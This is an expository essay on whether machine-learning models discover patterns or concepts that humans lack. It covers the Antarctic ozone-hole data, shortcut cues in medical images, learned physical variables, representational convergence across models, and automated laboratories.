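Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, say in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the popular story of the discovery is wrong. In that story, NASA's software threw away satellite readings that were too low to believe, and NASA discovered its mistake only after British scientists had published their own readings.

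Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. The Nimbus-7 satellite recorded ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere. NASA's software converted these measurements into ozone totals using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The lower cut-off was 180 units, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. Scientists had expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

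Processing was months behind, so NASA didn't reach the satellite readings from October 1983 until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team noticed the large number of flagged readings over Antarctica within hours. The team suspected a faulty instrument, soon ruled that out, and then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's ozone readings were normal, about twice the satellite's, but they were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. NASA got reliable confirmation only from the station's readings for October 1984.

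That December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for August 1985. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, using ground measurements from Halley Bay. They suggested that industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons were responsible.

Farman remembered NASA's part less favourably. In an interview that a reader quoted on RealClimate, he said the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and no one was looking, but added that "at least they didn't delete it". Bhartia and McPeters have a reason to defend their team, but the summary from December 1984 supports their claim that NASA knew about the low values before the British paper appeared.

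Because NASA had kept the readings, it could process them again. The team made rough profiles for lower totals by extending the trend between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. For example, if the ozone at some height was 40 units in the 250-unit profile and 30 in the 200-unit profile, it would be 20 in a 150-unit profile. The maps showed that the loss covered the whole continent, and later maps made with better profiles looked much the same.

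The case supports the weak claim, since the readings contradicted both the chemists' forecast and the range built into the software. It is less conceptually novel than the radio burst, because the satellite was supposed to measure ozone and only the size, place and timing of the loss were surprising. It also shows why cleaning a training set can be risky. Engineers who trained a network only on the unflagged readings would have discarded most of the evidence of the ozone hole.

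### Sex in photographs of the retina

Machine learning has found patterns in medical images that doctors hadn't noticed. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from one of their two data sources and 999 from the other.

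The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both tests. An AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The networks predicted age with an average error of about 3.3 years in the larger test, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. They did much worse on smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, and their estimates of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average.

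Poplin and colleagues mapped the image regions that mattered for each prediction. Ophthalmologists who didn't know which prediction each map was for reviewed 100 images. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller and less accurate networks, which may not have used the same cues as the main ones. A map can also show which region affected a prediction without showing which feature of that region mattered.

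### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists can't reliably tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found that ordinary neural networks can. (The journal version appeared in 2022, with Gichoya as first author.) They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, labelled with the race patients reported. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99 on images from the collection a network was trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the others.

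They then tested possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Reducing the brightest pixels to hide bone density barely affected the networks. Blanking out any one-ninth of the image made little difference either. Networks could identify race even after filtering removed so much of the image that radiologists couldn't tell it was an X-ray.

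Banerjee and colleagues thought that differences in scanners or procedures couldn't fully explain the networks' ability to identify race, partly because the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. Later research has made such differences look more important. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one study in which technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray, contributed strongly to predictions of race. In another, the number of pixels of each shade of grey was enough to identify race, without their positions.

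Sutariya and Petersen also tested how much information about race ends up in a network trained only to diagnose disease. They froze the network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64, whereas Banerjee and colleagues reported 0.86 for Black patients in a similar test. The groups and test images differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the difference is probably due to precautions Sutariya and Petersen took, such as using only front and back views and slightly altering the images during training.

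Cropping the images around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. It made no difference on X-rays from the original hospital. Some of the information about race may therefore lie outside the lungs, but the effect was small.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models distinguish racial groups by how hospitals took the X-rays, not by anatomy. Its system uses AI models to describe the differences between two sets of X-rays. The result is fairly weak evidence against an unknown anatomical cue, because the system can propose only differences it can put into words, and its top answer was right only 47% of the time on test cases where the difference was known.

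The problem extends beyond X-rays. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, using some training sets in which sex or race was unevenly represented. It found that the networks could use either one as a shortcut for the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcuts reported in other studies, including chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and a surgeon's pen marks on skin. An unexpected pattern that a network finds in a medical image may therefore reflect hospital practice rather than disease.

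### Why people can reread old records

People choose which variable an instrument records, but they can't choose everything that affects it. The Parkes telescope responded to any radio waves in its range, whether they came from a pulsar, a distant galaxy or something near the telescope. The brightness of an X-ray depends on the patient's body and on how the technician set up the machine. Unexpected discoveries and artefacts therefore get into data in the same way, and telling them apart requires knowing how people produced the data.

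Boyd's term "enriched evidence" covers the original records, the data from every later stage of processing, and notes on how people collected and processed them. If a result depends on a theory that scientists have since abandoned, they can go back to a stage before they applied it and reprocess the data. NASA did this with the ozone readings when its standard profiles proved too narrow.

Boyd's oldest example comes from Chinese astronomers, who sorted unusual objects in the sky into "guest stars", "rayed stars" and "broom stars". These categories don't match modern ones. Broom stars had tails and were clearly comets, but a guest star could be a supernova (an exploding star) or a comet with no visible tail. Historians have carefully interpreted the records and worked out that the supernova of 4 July 1054 stayed visible until 6 April 1056. Astronomers can use that date to test models of how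 supernovae fade, although nobody in the eleventh century had the concept of a supernova.

Sometimes too little information survives for this to work, and Boyd accepts that such evidence is lost. Notes also can't restore events that a detector never recorded. Boyd objects to Leonelli's description of data in shared databases as "liberated" from their origins, because people can't use data responsibly without knowing where they came from. A network can learn a pattern from data without this information, but people may then be unable to tell whether the pattern came from the world or the equipment.

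### Who supplied the concept

In the medical studies, the networks found new patterns, but people had chosen what to predict. The networks were trained to match labels for sex or race that came with the images. Race is an especially human category, since Banerjee and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct and rely on patients' own reports. The studies support the weak claim, because the images contained information that experts hadn't known was there.

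Retinal photographs may also offer some support for the strong claim. A network that predicts sex from them must compute something that differs between men and women, and ophthalmologists had no name for it. This is a better candidate for a new concept than the cue for race, because clinics have little reason to photograph men and women differently. But it could be a combination of small differences that anatomists could easily describe, and Poplin and colleagues' attention maps can't show whether it is.

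In the archive cases, people supplied the concept for something unexpected in the data. It is unclear whether a self-supervised network would have detected the radio burst. The Magellanic survey recorded 2,717 positions for 2.3 hours each, about 22 million seconds in total. The burst accounts for roughly one second of that, because it took about a third of a second to cross the receiver's frequencies and was clear at three positions. Learning to predict it would have almost no effect on a network's average error, which is what the network is trained to reduce.

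Lorimer's software flagged the burst, as an anomaly detector might have, but it also flagged about a million seconds of other data that it classified as interference. The astronomers picked out the burst because they knew how electrons in space delay radio waves, and they had a reason to care about a signal that had passed through so many electrons.

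## Whether models trained on measurements form concepts of their own

A test of the strong claim, that models can form concepts people lack, needs to give the model less human help than the labelled retinal photographs did. Several groups have trained models on physical data, much of it simulated, and then examined the quantities the models compute or the laws their predictions follow.

### State variables from video

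A physicist needs two numbers, called state variables, to describe a swinging pendulum completely: the angle of the arm and how fast that angle is changing. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, needs four. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal publication 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find the number of state variables, and the variables themselves, from video alone.

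They trained a network to predict the next two frames of a video from the current two, since a single frame can't show speed. Each frame held 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), and the network had to compress the frames into a much shorter list of internal numbers. Each moment of the video corresponds to a point in the space of those numbers.

If the system has d state variables, the points lie on a d-dimensional surface. The number of points within a small distance r of any given point then grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling r gives twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a sheet and 16 times as many on a four-dimensional surface. If doubling r gives 26 times as many, the estimate of d is 4.7, because 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26.

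Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team worked, reported an estimate of 4.7 state variables for the double pendulum. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and so got the correct answer of four. That rule comes from mechanics, although they describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the physics. The rule also doesn't always give the right answer. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that rerunning the method gave 3.52 for the double pendulum and 4.46 for an elastic pendulum. Both round to four, but the elastic pendulum has six state variables. A newer method gave 4.02 and 6.00 for the same two systems.

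Chen and colleagues then trained a second network to compress the first network's internal numbers into four variables, which were enough to predict the next frames. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but Chen told Columbia Engineering that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each time they restarted the program, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed.

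The same paper contains a more ordinary explanation of this result than the strong claim. The team trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four variables together. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. Four numbers from a standard compression method gave larger errors of about 17 degrees, and 197 and 322 degrees per second. So the four variables contained at least a rough version of the familiar ones, mixed together. The two mysterious variables were probably new coordinates for a state that physicists could already describe, as one would expect from the proof that data alone don't fix the variables. If one unfamiliar variable had suited the double pendulum especially well, it would probably have turned up again after a restart.

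Later researchers made the variables more like human ones. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the state space learned without added constraints as "highly disorganized", and adds constraints that make the variables change smoothly. The newer method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* also replaces sudden jumps with continuous change, and its variables closely resemble the ones people use. Smooth variables are easier to work with, but their resemblance to human variables is less surprising when engineers have required smoothness.

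### AI-Newton

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) avoid variables with unclear meanings by having their system define every concept as a formula or a measuring procedure. For each of 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, the system received the objects involved, their geometry, the experimental settings, and positions over time with some random error. It could combine these using algebra and differentiation, but it was not given the concepts of mass, energy or force.

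AI-Newton starts with simple concepts. It can define a ball's velocity as dx/dt, the rate at which its position x changes. It can define the ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a particular spring when hung from it, or by how quickly the ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. AI-Newton detected that the two gave equivalent numbers and kept only one.

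The system reached the conservation of energy by modifying a law that had failed. Total kinetic energy is the same before and after an elastic collision, but it isn't conserved when a ball is attached to a spring. The system searched for a simple term that would make the total constant again, and found the energy stored in the spring. It then added terms for gravity in the same way, which gave the full law. With a limit of 1,200 attempts, the system found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law.

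Fang and colleagues describe this as deriving laws from raw data without prior physical knowledge. But they produced the data by solving the equations of Newtonian mechanics, so the data were certain to follow those laws. They also decided that the world contains balls and springs, and that any quantity that stays constant should become a concept. Treating constant quantities as concepts is a good general rule, but physicists learned its value over centuries of work.

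AI-Newton is therefore good evidence that a system can start from simpler concepts and build useful ones it was not given. Because the paper's main results are rediscoveries, AI-Newton is weak evidence that a system can form concepts people lack. An unfamiliar concept in a system like this would be easy to inspect because it would appear as a formula.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

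A general-purpose neural network doesn't output formulas, so finding out what it has learned is harder. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

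Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by fitting ellipses. Newton explained them with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network was more like Kepler or Newton.

They tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the network a little further on a small dataset whose answers depended only on the state of a solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Then they looked at the answers it gave for other orbits, and repeated this with 100 such datasets. A network that relies on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states and usually different answers for orbits in different states, but this one often did the opposite.

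The researchers also trained the network further to predict the force, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found a different formula for each of the five samples. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true state.

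The strange formulas don't rule out the possibility that the network used a coherent law that people don't know. The search could use only masses and distance, and a simple law in other variables might look like nonsense when written in those. The inductive bias probe is better suited to the question. It checks which orbits the network treats alike, so a network with unusual variables could still pass if those variables described the same states. The orbit test only partly allowed for this, because its answers were simple functions of the standard variables. Still, the search found five different laws for five samples, which looks more like a collection of shortcuts than an unknown physics.

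Vafa and colleagues found one grouping that networks had formed on their own, in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, then trained one further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. Further tests suggested that networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same moves. This grouping is easy to describe, however, and follows from training the networks to predict only the next move.

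### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the orbit network failed because of avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code. Before training, the codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn where the bins were, and it learned only a rough map. Without an accurate map, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own errors.

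They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because the next position is approximately

x(next) = 2 × x(now) − x(previous) + (F/m) × Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees two positions has to work out only the last term, which depends on the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

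Liu and colleagues used linear probing to try to identify a network's method. They tried to calculate known quantities as weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. The R² values measure how closely the results matched those quantities.

| Past positions visible | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of data therefore led to Newton's concepts or Kepler's, depending on how many positions engineers let the network see. The networks that saw more positions also made better long-range predictions, so picking the most accurate model would have meant picking one with Kepler's concepts.

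This doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The sun's pull was the same in every orbit that Liu and colleagues simulated, so the force depended only on position, whereas the earlier network had to handle different masses. Vafa and colleagues also warn that a quantity can be recovered from a network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use it. But the reply shows that a failure to find Newton's concepts in one network is weak evidence about what other networks could learn from orbits.

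### How to compare two models

Researchers can also study a model's concepts by checking whether separately trained models organise things alike. A network's representation of an input is the list of internal numbers it computes for that input. Two models' lists may differ in length and use different axes, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Instead, they usually check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

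Suppose two models process the same 1,000 galaxies. For one galaxy, the three most similar galaxies are B, C and D according to the first model, and B, C and E according to the second. The two lists share two out of three galaxies, so the score for this galaxy is 0.67. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the galaxies. With k neighbours and n objects, unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1), or 0.003 here.

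The score depends only on which objects are close together, so a model that represented discs by size and brightness would have a perfect score when compared with one that used the rotated variables u and v. A high score therefore shows that two models represent the same objects as similar, but not that they use the same variables or that either uses human ones.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

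Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The researchers also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

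Part of their explanation is that a model trained on more tasks has fewer ways to do them all well, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also accept that models trained on different sensors may never have identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for the same effect in 59 scientific models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others take protein sequences or molecules written as lines of text. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Text-based and position-based models also had similar representations of small molecules, more so than language and vision models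 in the earlier work.

The results were different when Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on larger and more complex molecules, unlike the structures in their training data. Almost all of the models performed poorly, yet their representations were very similar. The team concludes that the representations had collapsed and were missing important chemical information. Similar representations are therefore evidence of a shared understanding of the world only if the models also predict well.

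### How much agreement there is

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the similarity scores used to support the hypothesis rise just because the models are bigger. Bigger models often represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity on scores that compare all the distances between inputs at once. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives two 24-layer models 576 chances to match well by luck.

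Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the objects, so that any remaining similarity must be accidental, and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still matched on which objects were neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some larger-scale relations also survive such a correction, but that exact distances match much less closely. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) is more favourable to the original idea, reporting that 44 vision and language models share the directions that lead from one sample to another.

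The number of objects also matters. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. If a collection contains few cars, both kinds of model will match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still hundreds of times what chance would give. They take the fall to mean that the models share broad categories but differ in the details. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

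Agreement between models can exist even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining agreement after training to shared design and data.

Philosophical critics doubt that agreement between models shows what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a network's internal state occurs both with skin tumours and with surgeons' pen marks, the correlation alone can't show whether the state represents tumours, pen marks or anything that is one or the other. Two networks trained on the same hospital's photographs could agree perfectly, and we still wouldn't know which of these they represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align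 but finds no good reason to conclude that they are converging on an underlying reality.

### One world or shared data

Models may agree because the world has a single structure that any good predictor has to capture, or because they learned from the same datasets and simulations. In the first case, human concepts would be less parochial than people fear, provided they also match that structure. Isaac's argument about the Avogadro constant suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart, since agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common.

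The models of matter that predict energies were trained on results from density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating the behaviour of electrons, and not on laboratory measurements. Models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than models with the same design and different data. Shared data may also partly explain why models that performed better were more similar to the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues scored the models on the OMat24 dataset, which was also in the best model's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend both to score well and to resemble the best model, even if none of them had learned anything deeper about matter.

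The agreement between text-based and position-based models is harder to explain this way, because their training data were very different. But chemists invented the text notation to record a molecule's atoms and bonds, and the small molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which depend mostly on those bonds. So the agreement suggests that the chemists' concept of a bond captures something real about these molecules, which mildly supports the first reading.

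Astronomy offers a test in which the models share less scientific data. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eleven families of models on telescope data. Most of the models had been trained on everyday images. Larger models' representations were better for estimating a galaxy's redshift, stellar mass and rate of star formation. Models whose representations gave better estimates also had more overlap in which galaxies they placed close together, even when one representation came from images and the other from spectra. This overlap couldn't have come from a shared astronomical catalogue, though the models may have learned similar features from similar photographs.

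Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, applied a stricter test in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. They compared 36 models' representations of the same objects as seen by different telescopes, and in all 139 comparisons found significant agreement in which objects were neighbours. They then fitted a formula to estimate redshift from a model's representations of one telescope's images, and applied it to the same model's representations of another telescope's images. The average R² was 0.503 within one survey, but every R² across surveys was negative, with a median of −1.43.

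This is weaker evidence against the first reading than it sounds. A formula with an R² of 0.5 leaves an error variance equal to half the total variance. If the second telescope's images shifted every estimate by 1.4 standard deviations, the R² would fall to 1 − (0.5 + 1.4²) = −1.46, even if the estimates ranked the galaxies exactly as before. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether one formula works unchanged, and that other researchers have improved transfer by adapting models to a new survey. Their result shows that agreement about neighbours doesn't guarantee that physical quantities are encoded in the same way, but it leaves open whether the agreement came from the galaxies or from similar training.

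Weather data would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could train four groups of networks with the same design. The first would be trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, the second on a simulation made with ERA5's physics model, the third on satellite observations alone, and the fourth only on observations from thermometers, balloons and other direct instruments. Researchers would then test whether the groups treat the same days as similar, focusing on conditions that the physics model is known to get wrong, such as winter nights in Europe.

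If shared simulations cause the agreement, the first two groups should resemble each other in those conditions and differ from the other two. If the atmosphere causes it, the two observation-only groups should agree despite sharing no instruments, and should agree more as their forecasts improve. Researchers would need to include untrained networks to measure the effect of the shared design, and shuffle the days to measure accidental similarity. Even then, agreement between the observation-only groups would partly reflect the human choice to measure similar quantities with both sets of instruments.

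### Recognising an unfamiliar concept

If a network did form a concept that people lack, the usual tools might miss it, because they start from concepts that people have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing "requires us to know what to look for a priori". They could probe for force because they knew its true value at every point, but nobody can supply true values for a quantity that has no definition.

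A probe can also translate an unfamiliar concept into a familiar one. If a network represents discs by u and v, the two mixtures of size and brightness, a researcher who probes for size or brightness will recover it exactly and may report that the network has that concept. Either report would be true in the sense that the network contains the information, but neither would mention u or v, the variables the network actually uses.

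Methods that search for formulas have a similar limit, since they can combine only the variables and operations they are given. Systems that describe differences in words, like the one for chest X-rays, also have a similar limit. In each case, a failure to find anything new is weak evidence that nothing new is there.

Some methods depend less on names. Chen and colleagues' method of counting variables could show that a system needs six variables when scientists know of only four, although the estimates would have to be more reliable than they were for the pendulums. Researchers can also subtract everything that known quantities explain and study the rest. Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift from the models' representations, and most of the agreement about neighbours remained. The models therefore shared something about these galaxies beyond those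 three quantities. It could easily be shape, size or another property that astronomers already measure, and researchers would have to subtract all of those too before suspecting a new concept.

If anything were still left, researchers could change that part of the representation and see whether the predictions change. Duraphe and colleagues propose such experiments, in which changing a shared feature should have matching effects for different telescopes. The results would show whether the network uses a quantity that can be recovered from its representation.

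It is also unclear how different a new concept has to be from existing ones. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity, so anyone with the concepts of mass and velocity could have written it down. It became important because it simplified the laws of collisions. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' variables could still be important even though familiar quantities can be calculated from them. A better reason to doubt their importance is that they changed at every restart, and nobody has used them to state a simpler law for the double pendulum.

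## Letting machines choose the measurements

People chose what went into almost every dataset described so far. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton think AI systems should get their data from their own experience, by acting on the world and recording what happens. If machines choose the measurements, human selection may no longer limit what they can learn.

### Learning from consequences

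*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI developers will soon have used up the best human data, and that such data can't contain breakthroughs nobody has made yet. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by interacting with proof-checking software.

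Silver and Sutton also worry that AI systems will inherit human mistakes. A system trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by running experiments. Without similar contact with the world, they write, an AI system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

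Silver and Sutton have in mind systems that learn by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. If a chemist scores a system's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the system learns to propose experiments the chemist likes, and it isn't rewarded for good ideas the chemist underrates. Silver and Sutton would replace such scores with "grounded rewards" from the environment, such as the measured level of carbon dioxide in the air.

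Someone still has to decide which signals to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could turn it into a formula using heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would then adjust the formula. People invented many of the signals they list, such as profit and exam results. In their example of a search for stronger materials, a simulator calculates the strength, so the system would be learning the consequences of physicists' equations.

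People can set a goal without specifying how to reach it, though. People wrote the rules of chess and decided what counts as winning, but AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that pursuing even one simple reward in a complex environment may require a wide range of abilities. If so, a system told only to make a stronger material might come up with its own concepts of what makes materials strong.

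### What setting a variable adds

Acting on the world also provides evidence that observation alone can't. Suppose a biologist checks whether two genes, A and B, are on or off in a large number of cells. Both are on in 40% of the cells, both are off in 40%, only A is on in 10%, and only B is on in 10%.

Perhaps A is on in a random half of the cells and causes B to match it 80% of the time. Both genes are then on in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cells, and only A is on in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. But if B is on in a random half of the cells and causes A to match it 80% of the time, the percentages are the same. They are also the same if neither gene affects the other and both respond to a hidden third factor, which each matches about 89% of the time. Checking another million cells would not help the biologist choose between these explanations.

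Now suppose the biologist can switch either gene on.

| What is true | Chance that B is on after switching A on | Chance that A is on after switching B on |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 80% | 50% |
| B causes A | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 50% | 50% |

If A causes B, switching on A in 100 cells should leave B on in about 80 of them, compared with about 50 otherwise. Chance typically shifts these counts by only four or five, so one such experiment would usually show whether A causes B. If the first two accounts seem equally likely, switching on A in a single cell provides, on average, about 0.07 bits of information on which is right, while looking at an undisturbed cell provides none.

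Passive data can sometimes show which variable causes which, given extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the random errors. A fixed dataset can also contain the results of other people's interventions, as a table of chemical reactions does. A model can learn causes from those results, but it can't run experiments that are missing from the dataset.

Interventions depend on theory too. If the chemical that switches on A also acts directly on B, then B will come on more often even if A has no effect on it, and the biologist has to know enough about the chemical to rule this out. The available controls also affect which variables seem natural. In the disc example, if a machine had one control for the mixture u and another for the mixture v, its interventions would give no grounds for preferring size and brightness.

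### A robot laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, the results of one set of automated experiments determine which ones the machines run next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the idea to two robots, Adam, which studied the functions of yeast genes, and Eve, which screened compounds for early drug discovery. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since updated Eve with large language models and automated reasoning, and used it to study brewer's yeast. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a repeating cycle:

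1. **Hypothesis.** The researchers supplied the yeast's genome, its metabolism and the results of previous studies. From these the system picked out promising biological questions.
2. **Choice of experiment.** It recommended experiments to test its hypotheses.
3. **Execution.** Automated equipment ran the experiments on yeast.
4. **Measurement.** The system evaluated the outcomes.
5. **Update.** It refined its understanding in light of the new evidence and went round again.

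Wik reports that the system made new biological discoveries and validated them in the laboratory. Ross King, the study's senior author and the creator of both robots, says people are still essential for setting research priorities and interpreting what the results mean for science more broadly.

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe AI agents that develop new skills for laboratory robots. In a run at the University of Toronto, the task was to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, out of cadmium sulphide. The system worked out how to handle the liquids, seal and move the samples, and measure their light. The robots then prepared and tested 96 small wells in 19 stages, using different acidities and reagents and keeping the wells at 60 °C for eight hours. This produced a map of how brightly each well glowed over time.

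| What people chose or approved | Yeast | Quantum dots |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Brewer's yeast | Cadmium sulphide |
| Instruments | Eve, originally designed for drug discovery | Laboratory equipment and robot arms |
| Variables | The genes and metabolism in the supplied records | Acidity and reagents |
| Success | Progress on priorities that people set | A goal that researchers set |

These choices can hide an unexpected result even when the machine runs the experiment perfectly. The quantum-dot map shows light at a wavelength of 560 nanometres, so a well whose crystals glowed only at 700 nanometres would look dark on it.

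Judgements about whether an experiment succeeded can also be wrong. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the paper later needed a correction because outside researchers had questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A system rewarded for each "new material" would have learned from the same doubtful judgements.

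*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) says that evidence of AI completing the whole loop, from hypothesis to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". Each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas a program can check a candidate answer to a mathematical problem almost for free.

### Two companies that want nature to mark the answers

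Periodic Labs is an American company founded by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. Cubuk says in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) that one goal is to discover new superconductors, and that theory and simulation aren't enough to find them. The company combines language models and physics simulations with a high-throughput laboratory in California.

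Fedus explained the need for a laboratory in a podcast interview, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Published data on materials are noisy, papers leave out important details, and almost nobody reports failures. Fedus argues that even a superintelligent system that had read everything could only produce hypotheses, and would need experiments to find out which are true. Periodic therefore wants its own negative results as well as its successes.

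This is mainly a complaint about selection and missing detail, and a laboratory is a sensible remedy for both. But Fedus doesn't think numbers are enough without human context. The company records the hypothesis behind each experiment and how the scientists ran it, because old simulation data would be almost useless to someone who didn't know what they were for. The team tried having scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but the scientists disliked it and now use voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

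In September 2026 the company released its first model, Periodic Neon. It has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory, and says the model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic built. Reading these patterns is useful for any automated search for materials, but it involves concepts crystallographers already have.

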